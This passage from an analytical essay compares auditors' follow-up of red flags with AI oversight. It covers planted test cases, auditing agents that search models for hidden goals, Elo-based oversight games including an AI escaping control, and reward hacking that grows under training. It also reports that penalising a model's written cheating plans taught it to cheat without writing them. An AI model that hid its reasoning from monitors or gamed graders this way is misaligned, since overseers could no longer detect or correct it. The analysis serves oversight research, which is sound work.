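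Suppose a developer plants 50 records of misconduct in a month's agent logs. The overseer flags 45 of them, people investigate 36 of those flags, and they correctly recognise the misconduct in 30. In the earlier formula, the detection rate (s) is 90 per cent, the follow-up rate (f) is 80 per cent and the share of investigations that reach the right answer (c) is about 83 per cent. The whole process therefore catches 60 per cent of the planted records. A test of the overseer alone would have measured only the 90 per cent detection rate, and the developer might have spent money improving the overseer when it was already the best-performing stage.

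The developer can also estimate how much real misconduct it missed. If the same people and overseer found 12 real cases that month, and they find 60 per cent of all cases, there were probably about 20, of which they missed eight. This estimate is rough because, with 50 planted records, the true overall detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 74 per cent.

A more serious problem is that the planted cases may be easier to find than the real ones. If people and the overseer find only 30 per cent of real cases, then the 12 they found were out of 40, and they missed 28 rather than eight. Researchers tend to invent the kinds of misconduct they already know about. Copies of past incidents would be more realistic, but they would include only cases that someone caught. A developer could instead ask a capable model to misbehave as subtly as it can, although that would test the overseer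 against what the model treats as subtle.

Planting cases could also make reviewers more attentive. If only two out of 200 alerts are real, a reviewer will usually find nothing and may stop looking carefully. Adding ten planted cases would raise the share worth finding from 1 per cent to nearly 6 per cent (12 out of 210). If reviewers get credit for planted cases, then by the earlier calculation of personal gains and losses, the reward for a correct find would need to be only about 17 times the loss from a wasted investigation to make investigating worthwhile, instead of 99 times. The developer would have to reveal the planted cases soon afterwards so that nobody responded to an incident that never happened.

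Audit firms could do something similar by adding false entries to the copy of the ledger that a team receives. The FRC describes tests of tools and pilots on real audits, but no test of this kind. Firms have reason to hesitate, because the team would spend paid hours chasing invented problems, and an entry that someone forgot to remove could affect a real opinion. A developer that controls its own logs can run the exercise much more cheaply.

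A less intrusive approach is to use old cases with known answers to test the overseer and the rule for when to involve a person. The rule might, for example, send every case below a certain confidence score to a person. *READY or Not* describes how to run this test without overstating the results. The evaluator uses one set of cases to choose the cheapest rule that reaches a target level of reliability, then tests that rule, unchanged, on cases not used to choose it. Separate cases are needed because, among many possible rules, one will usually look good on the first set partly by luck.

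The result is stated with the conditions under which it holds, much like the record of limitations that only two British audit firms kept in their templates. One condition is that human reviewers behave as assumed. If they get tired or defer to the AI, the system will be less reliable than it was in the test. The test is also harder to run when a person can interrupt an agent halfway through. An evaluator can replay saved cases if people only review finished work, but an interruption changes what the agent does next, so the agent has to do the task again.

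### When experts disagree about the answer

These tests require someone to know the right answers. That is fairly easy when the question is whether an agent deleted a file without permission, but much harder when an AI system has to judge whether a piece of safety research is worth doing. Companies may want AI to make such judgments if AI research becomes too fast for people to review.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested models on this kind of judgment in *TASTE*, a project within Anthropic's fellowship programme. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write research proposals, then asked experienced AI safety researchers to score them from one to five. For each question, four researchers read the proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and a model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred.

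The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 per cent of the pairs, or about 55 of 92. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77 per cent. Guessing would get 50 per cent on average, or 46 pairs, and almost every model scored close enough to that for chance to explain the difference. Fable 5's margin of error is roughly ten percentage points either way, so the evidence that it did worse than a human researcher would is stronger than the evidence that it did better than guessing.

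Before the discussions, researchers' agreement was 53 per cent. It rose to 68 per cent after discussion, counting only judgments that the researchers called strongly confident, and to 77 per cent once Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They calculated the 77 per cent figure by taking each proposal's score from a randomly chosen researcher in the other discussion pair. A more usual method compares only pairs of proposals that another researcher had scored in full. It gives 83 per cent but covers 50 of the 92 pairs.

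The benchmark therefore leaves out most of the cases where experts disagree, which may be the ones where a developer would most like help. Agreement also doesn't show which proposal was best, because nobody carried them all out to see which led to better research. An inspector's grade has a similar weakness, since it shows that another expert approved of the auditor's work, not that the accounts were correct.

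Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong also objected that the researchers could discuss their judgments, while the models could not. One of the paper's authors agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their judgments. The author still thought that giving a model more time to reason was a better comparison than having it imitate a conversation, and noted that Fable 5 improved with more reasoning while other models did not. Another reader estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so more time might have changed their answers too.

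Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 per cent of 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it agreed on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models put too much weight on how well a proposal answers the question it was given, whereas a researcher might prefer one that strays from the question but would teach us more. A model that makes this mistake resembles the auditor who judges a test by how much of the ledger it covers, because both replace a hard judgment with an easier one.

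Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models at general agentic work but scored near chance on the benchmark, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better judge of research. A developer that upgrades an overseer's underlying model would have to test the new version on the specific judgments it will make.

Models do much better on questions that an experiment can answer. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave 20 models eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every model. Sherburn measured how much computing each model needed to match the best attempt by a human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the experts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each run cost about a thirtieth as much.

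The two benchmarks tested different models on different tasks, so the contrast does not prove that measurable results make the difference. But we would expect such a contrast, because developers can most easily train models on work that a computer can score. Even on that work, the rate of improvement depends on the measure. The best models' results have doubled about every three months since December 2025 when measured by computing efficiency. Their final scores took nearly 15 months to double and show no sign of a recent acceleration.

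Expert opinion may also become a weaker standard as models improve. According to FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, speakers at its *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) raised the problem of benchmarks on which models have already overtaken the expert graders. If a model disagrees with the experts on such a benchmark, its developer cannot easily tell whether the model or the answer key is wrong.

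For research proposals, a developer could eventually get better answers by recording an AI judge's ranking before any work starts, funding some proposals that the judge liked and some that it did not, and comparing the results a year later. It would need to include the disliked ones deliberately, because otherwise the good ideas that the judge had rejected would go unnoticed, like errors that an auditor misses and nobody later finds.

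## What changes when AI also investigates the flags

An AI overseer can investigate flags as well as raise them. In OpenAI's internal monitoring, for example, an investigating agent looks into suspicious cases before any person sees them. This raises a serious objection to using auditors' follow-up rates as a guide. Auditors neglected flags because they had little time and because awkward questions annoyed their clients. An AI investigator is cheap to run and has no client relationship or career to protect. If both causes of low follow-up disappear, the audit record may be of little use for predicting how AI oversight will work.

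### Did auditors only lack time?

Scarce time and awkwardness certainly mattered, since supervisors gave auditors little credit for investigations that used up the budget and found nothing. But every group in the Dutch experiment had the same budget and deadline, so these pressures cannot explain why a memo more than doubled the share of auditors who would have pursued or reported the red flag in an inherited test. Many auditors without the memo seem to have missed the red flag, and extra time would have helped them only if they had spent it on the right chart.

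The explanations audit firms commonly give for poor work, listed in the FRC's 2026 annual review, are similarly mixed. Some are partly about time, such as poor planning and senior reviewers getting involved too late. But the FRC also attributes weak challenge to auditors' reliance on last year's work, neglect of areas that seem routine, and confirmation and familiarity biases.

An AI investigator might avoid some of these biases because it has not spent five years working with the same finance director, but it can pick them up from the people who instruct it. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who uploads last year's memo as background. Some of the memo is no longer true, so the AI tool gives priority to the wrong things and leaves out important points.

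Scarce time and awkwardness therefore explain part of the low follow-up, but the experiments do not show how large a part.

### What AI agents do in audit firms

Audit firms have started to give AI agents some investigative work. In April 2025 KPMG (2025) announced agents for checking expenses against supporting documents, searching for liabilities missing from a company's accounts, and testing accrued expenses (costs incurred but not yet paid). It planned to add agents over the following year for testing controls and analysing financial statements.

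People directed these agents closely. According to a Wall Street Journal article of April 2026, reprinted in Controllers Council's *Why audit firms are rewriting the role of the modern accountant*, KPMG staff prompted each agent to do a small set of tasks, evaluated the results and passed them to the next agent. KPMG planned to hand much of this coordination to "orchestration agents", each of which might manage more than 20 others. Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026) reports that an orchestration agent chooses the best agent for each task and starts the next steps. KPMG intended to try this first on physical asset values and revenue processes.

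According to a KPMG presentation described in the Journal article, human audit teams would no longer do routine testing within two to three years. People would still review the tests, help collect data and assess risks. Leaders at some of the four largest firms estimated that agents would contribute 20 to 30 per cent of a typical audit by 2029.

The other firms' plans differ. PwC has a tool that matches information between two sets of records. It can read 30 types of client document, whereas six months earlier it could read only basic PDFs. Deloitte presents its agents as an aid to human auditors. EY is piloting agents that choose which figures to test and request supporting evidence. The client's agents collect the evidence, EY's agents use it to prepare working papers, and people review them.

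EY's pilot shows that removing awkwardness solves only part of the problem. An agent can ask another agent many unwelcome questions without embarrassing anyone, but the answers still come from the company under audit. EY would need to check that the client's agent had sent everything relevant, unaltered, just as an auditor must with a file from the client's finance department.

EY (2026) says it is embedding AI agents in a platform that serves 160,000 audits and processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of journal entries a year. That averages nearly nine million lines per audit, more than any team could read. EY expects its agents to support every audit activity by 2028, but the announcement gives few details of what they will do.

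Auditors' use of AI seems well behind the announcements, as their use of analytics was when the Norwegian researchers counted it. The FRC reported in July 2026 that some firms were using generative AI to perform audit procedures and write documentation, but its inspectors had seen only limited use on audits in the past year. Older AI tools, such as those that score transactions or match evidence automatically, were more common. The FRC nonetheless expected agents to emerge "in the near future".

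In the most ambitious test so far, KPMG had 100 agents review a major company's financial statements while a human team audited the same company, according to *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, 2026). The Irish Times (2026), in *AI asked ‘better questions’ than KPMG accountants in pilot audit of effectiveness*, describes the trial as the firm's first AI-based audit of a UK-listed company, a member of the FTSE 250 index of medium-sized companies. *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans* (Ingham, 2026) reports that KPMG considered the agents nearly as good as its people.

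Cath Burnet, KPMG's head of audit in Britain, said that the AI agents went "deeper" than the human team and sometimes asked better questions. But people told the agents what to do, gave them data from earlier audits, checked their work throughout and signed off on the results. Burnet also said the technology could not yet handle thousands of audits, as Kobie reports.

A side-by-side trial can reveal questions the human team had not thought of, but it cannot give a detection rate because nobody knows which errors both teams missed. With only one company, it is also hard to separate the agents' contribution from that of the people who directed them. KPMG kept its normal audit alongside the trial, which fits the earlier prediction that firms add new evidence before they remove old evidence.

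### What people still sign

Regulators have not let firms pass responsibility to AI agents. The FRC says in *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026) that "the human auditor is always accountable", meaning both the firm and the person who signs the audit report. Hood (2026) reports in *PCAOB's Logothetis* that Jim Logothetis, chair of the PCAOB in the United States, thinks AI will strengthen accounting but can do only part of an auditor's job.

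A person can be accountable for a conclusion without checking every step behind it. The FRC's guidance describes two hypothetical tools that leave people with very different amounts to read. The first summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings. The auditor must still read the minutes, because the firm is not confident that the summary alone will be good enough.

The second tool looks for contracts in which the company may have recorded revenue wrongly:

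1. A language model extracts terms that may indicate risk, such as bonuses or refunds.
2. It evaluates the terms that need judgement, and asks a person if it is not sure enough.
3. A separate component combines the results into a risk score for each contract.
4. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a threshold.

The auditor considers whether the tool's overall result fits what the team knows about the company, and watches for signs of a wider problem while testing the selected contracts, but doesn't have to check the score of each contract. A risky contract with a low score may therefore get no individual attention, even though people follow up everything the tool selects.

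The FRC accepts in principle that a firm may tolerate more mistakes from an AI tool if the audit as a whole becomes less likely to miss a material misstatement. This could be reasonable if the tool reads every contract and auditors would otherwise read a sample of 40. But the firm has to know roughly how often the tool is wrong, and the FRC's guidance relies heavily on tests before release to find out.

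### How an AI investigator examines a model

In AI safety, an automated auditing agent usually investigates a model rather than a set of documents. Researchers train a target model to have a hidden goal or habit, then see whether the agent can discover it. The agent works roughly as follows:

1. It talks to the target about many subjects and notes any odd answers.
2. It writes down a hypothesis that would explain them.
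3. It designs new prompts to which the target should respond differently depending on whether the hypothesis is true. With more access, it can also examine the target's internal calculations or search its training data.
4. It revises the hypothesis or drops it and starts again.
5. It reports what it believes the hidden behaviour is, with the evidence, and a grader compares the report with the known answer.

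Suppose a target keeps recommending one brand of camera. The agent might suspect a hidden preference for the brand, or a habit of recommending popular products. It could ask for a recommendation in a field where the brand is unpopular. If the target still recommended the brand, that would favour a hidden preference, and repeated trials would show whether the result was a fluke.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such agents at Anthropic in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single investigator identified the root cause of one model's hidden behaviour in 13 per cent of attempts. When another agent combined the findings of many parallel investigations, success rose to 42 per cent. A second type of agent builds tests for a behaviour that someone has already described, and its tests distinguished altered models from normal ones 88 per cent of the time. A third searches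 widely for anything worrying, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours.

These figures come from mid-2025 models, and today's agents would probably do better. The gap between the tasks may last longer, because an agent given a precise description of a problem has a much easier job than one that must work out what is wrong from scattered symptoms, and many flags are closer to scattered symptoms.

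*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not reveal when asked. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not improve the investigating agent's results. The agent did best with tools that used other models to generate varied prompts for the model under investigation. A developer therefore has to test the agent and its tools together. An audit firm likewise cannot tell from a tool's accuracy alone how its auditors will use it.

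AI investigators should also be better at some questions than others. Reid and colleagues point out that agents do well in software engineering partly because a computer can check the results and mistakes surface quickly. They struggle more in areas like law or long-term planning, where nobody can check an answer right away. An AI investigator should therefore find it easier to establish whether an agent deleted a file than whether the agent was trying to hide something.

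### A person still has to act

An AI that can follow up every flag could improve overall detection even if it is a mediocre investigator. In the earlier calculation, where the tool flagged 90 per cent of problems, people who followed up 26 per cent of the flags detected 19 per cent of problems overall. An AI that followed up every flag would match this if it was right only 21 per cent of the time. To match people who followed up 54 per cent of flags, it would have to be right 43 per cent of the time. This is the best argument for the objection, because a low follow-up rate leaves a lot of room for improvement.

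But the calculation ignores false alarms, and someone has to deal with the ones the investigator confirms. The table shows what would reach a person from the million-entry ledger if an AI investigator confirmed 80 per cent of the correct flags and 2 per cent of the false ones.

| | Correct flags | False flags | Total | Hours at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI investigation | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 | 1,680 |
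| After the AI investigation | 72 | 200 | 272 | 45 |

The AI investigator raised precision from about 1 to 26 per cent, which made an impossible job manageable. Auditors become more skeptical when a tool raises fewer false alarms, so people may also take the remaining flags more seriously. But the investigator also dismissed 18 correct flags, which nobody may look at again. A person who sees "investigated, no problem found" has even less reason to reopen a case than one who sees that a tool never flagged it.

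A second AI investigator would recover fewer of those 18 if it tended to miss the same things as the first, as in the earlier example of two checkers. The FRC suggests that one model can usefully review another's work, and that even the same model may find mistakes in its own work if it gets different instructions for the review.

Acting on the findings is still awkward when AI does the investigating. If an investigation confirms that a model misled its users, somebody may have to delay a launch, tell a colleague that a training method has failed or withdraw a product. An AI investigator can write the report without embarrassment, but the person who receives it is still under pressure from a manager and a deadline. More evidence may make the report harder to dismiss, but it could also give a reluctant manager more details to dispute, as happened when auditors faced a client with a plausible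 case.

Impatience can also affect how people set up the investigator. OpenAI tuned its code reviewer to raise fewer false alarms, accepting that it would miss some problems. A developer could tune the investigator the same way, so that it closes most cases quickly and rarely bothers anyone. Its follow-up rate would be 100 per cent, but many of its investigations might be as superficial as those of an auditor who accepts a manager's first explanation.

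The objection therefore holds against one use of the audit record, because how often tired auditors open flags is a poor guide to how often software will. The record is still relevant to what people do with the results, how far they trust a clean report and whether the underlying evidence was sound.

### When the overseer is weaker than the model

An AI overseer may have to check a model that is much more capable than itself. An auditor may face a clever fraudster, but does not expect the next fraudster to be far more capable than the last. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) studies how the chance of successful oversight changes as the capability gap between the overseer and the model grows.

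They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a model trying to get past it, and rated the players with Elo scores, a system best known from chess. If a player's rating is g points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A player 400 points behind wins about 9 per cent of the time.

A model's general capability differs from its skill at a particular kind of oversight, so Engels and colleagues estimated how the two were related in four games. In Debate, models argue before a judge. In Mafia, players try to identify hidden enemies among them. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a weakness that another model has hidden in a program. Wargames simulates a conflict with an AI trying to escape control.

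They also studied nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted overseer of the next model. The table shows the success rates they estimated when the final model was 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general capability.

| Game | Estimated success of nested oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
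| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fell further with larger gaps. Even in the most favourable game, oversight failed almost half the time.

Whether a chain of overseers works better than a single check depends on how much the task favours the overseer. If neither side has an advantage beyond its rating, an overseer rated 400 points below the model it checks succeeds 9 per cent of the time. Splitting that gap into two checks of 200 points raises the success rate of each to 24 per cent, but both must succeed, so the chain works only 6 per cent of the time. If the task favours the overseer by 400 points, perhaps because it can see everything the other model does, the single check succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Each of the two smaller checks then succeeds 76 per cent of the time, and the chain 58 per cent.

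So a developer that wants to use weaker overseers should first try to make the task favour them, for instance by giving them records that the overseen model cannot see or change. The exact percentages are less useful for planning, because games between models are much simpler than real oversight and the models have since improved.

Oversight can also work when the overseer is less capable than the agent. In one of their tests, Overman and Bayati applied their method for adjusting an agent's caution to an agent that was deliberately trying to do harm on programming tasks, and weaker overseers still kept it in check. The method relies only on how far each action departs from a cautious alternative, so the overseers did not have to understand the agent's plan.

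The method works only if that alternative, such as leaving the code unchanged, is safe. It also fails if the stronger agent can hide that harm has occurred, because nothing will prompt the system to become more cautious. The audit equivalent would be a company that could stop any unusual payment but found out about fraud only when the fraudster admitted it.

### When training acts on the score

People play almost no part when an AI overseer grades a model in reinforcement learning. The training system immediately uses each score to update the model, and nobody investigates individual grades. If the grader rewards a bad answer, the model becomes more likely to give similar ones, whereas an audit tool that misses a false invoice leaves only that invoice in the accounts.

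Suppose a model uses a dishonest shortcut in one of every 100 attempts. The grader never detects the shortcut and always gives it full marks, while honest attempts earn half marks on average. In a simplified form of training where each round makes a behaviour more common in proportion to its score, the ratio of dishonest to honest attempts doubles every round.

| Round of training | Share of attempts that use the shortcut |
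|---|---|
| Start | 1% |
| After 3 rounds | 7% |
| After 7 rounds | 56% |
| After 10 rounds | 91% |

Real training algorithms work differently and usually change a model more gradually, but they also favour whatever scores best. An error that affects 1 per cent of grades at the start can therefore matter far more than its initial rarity implies. The grader's average accuracy on ordinary answers would not reveal the problem, because training steers the model towards the unusual answers that the grader gets wrong.

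The model may also learn to avoid detection. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes using a monitor to read a model's written reasoning for plans to cheat on coding tasks. When the researchers penalised the model for such plans, it could learn to keep cheating without writing them down, and the monitor then raised fewer flags.

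This is a reason to keep some overseers out of training. A developer can train the model on one overseer's scores and use a second overseer only to check the result, so that training puts no direct pressure on the model to satisfy the second. The separation weakens if staff keep changing the training until the second overseer reports no problems, because they are selecting for models that pass its check. An auditor would have a similar problem if they told a company every year exactly which invoices the tool would test.

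### Which differences change the predictions

AI oversight differs from auditing in several ways that should make follow-up either better or worse than the audit record suggests.

| Difference from auditing | Likely effect on AI oversight |
|---|---|
| Developers can replay an agent's run | Investigations reach the right answer more often |
| Developers can plant test cases cheaply | They find out sooner how much they miss |
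| An investigation can be repeated at little cost | Follow-up rises, and accuracy may also rise |
| Agents and overseers work very fast | Overseers stop more problems early, but people fall behind |
| The overseen model may adapt to the check | Detection gets worse over time |
| No long-established profession, liability or inspection | Methods change faster, but fewer people have to act on what they find |

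Replay may be the most useful of these. An auditor cannot rerun a manager's decision to see whether the manager would have approved a payment without a bonus at stake, but a developer that has saved an agent's instructions and surroundings can rerun the agent with one detail changed. Suppose an agent deleted a log after reading that a test was under way. The developer could rerun the task 100 times with that information and 100 times without it. If the agent deleted the log in 40 of the first set and two of the second, the developer would have good evidence that the information had prompted the deletion. Replay is harder when the run involved a live website or another company's agent, which may not behave the same way twice.

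Repeated attempts help more when an investigator fails at random than when it always fails on the same cases. Suppose it solves 13 per cent of cases. If it has an independent 13 per cent chance on every attempt, ten attempts give a 75 per cent chance that at least one is right. But if it always solves the same 13 per cent of cases, ten attempts solve no more cases than one. Someone must also recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, so the gain will usually be smaller than in the first calculation. The FRC's guidance recommends trying a task several times, or with different models, for similar reasons.

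An AI overseer can block an action before it takes effect, whereas auditors usually examine transactions months after they happen. But Reid and colleagues warn of systems in which oversight becomes overloaded faster than people can intervene. If AI investigators confirm 30 serious cases an hour and a team can decide only ten an hour, 160 cases will be waiting at the end of an eight-hour day. The team would have to let the AI decide some of them or stop the agents until it caught up.

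Fraudsters also adapt by learning what auditors check. But a fraudster's trick usually stays within one company, while a developer may run thousands of copies of the same model. If training has taught the model to get past an overseer, every copy may be able to do it. A detection rate measured before training could therefore be far too high for the trained model, so the developer would have to measure it again after training.

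The absence of an established profession has a more mixed effect. AI developers can adopt a better overseer within weeks, without waiting nine years for an auditing standard to be updated. But an auditor who ignores a serious flag risks a poor inspection, a lawsuit and the loss of the right to practise. Those risks gave auditors a personal reason to care about the answer, although they did not make every auditor investigate and sometimes encouraged caution about new tools. If an AI investigator wrongly closes a case at an AI company, there may be no one who is personally accountable for the decision.
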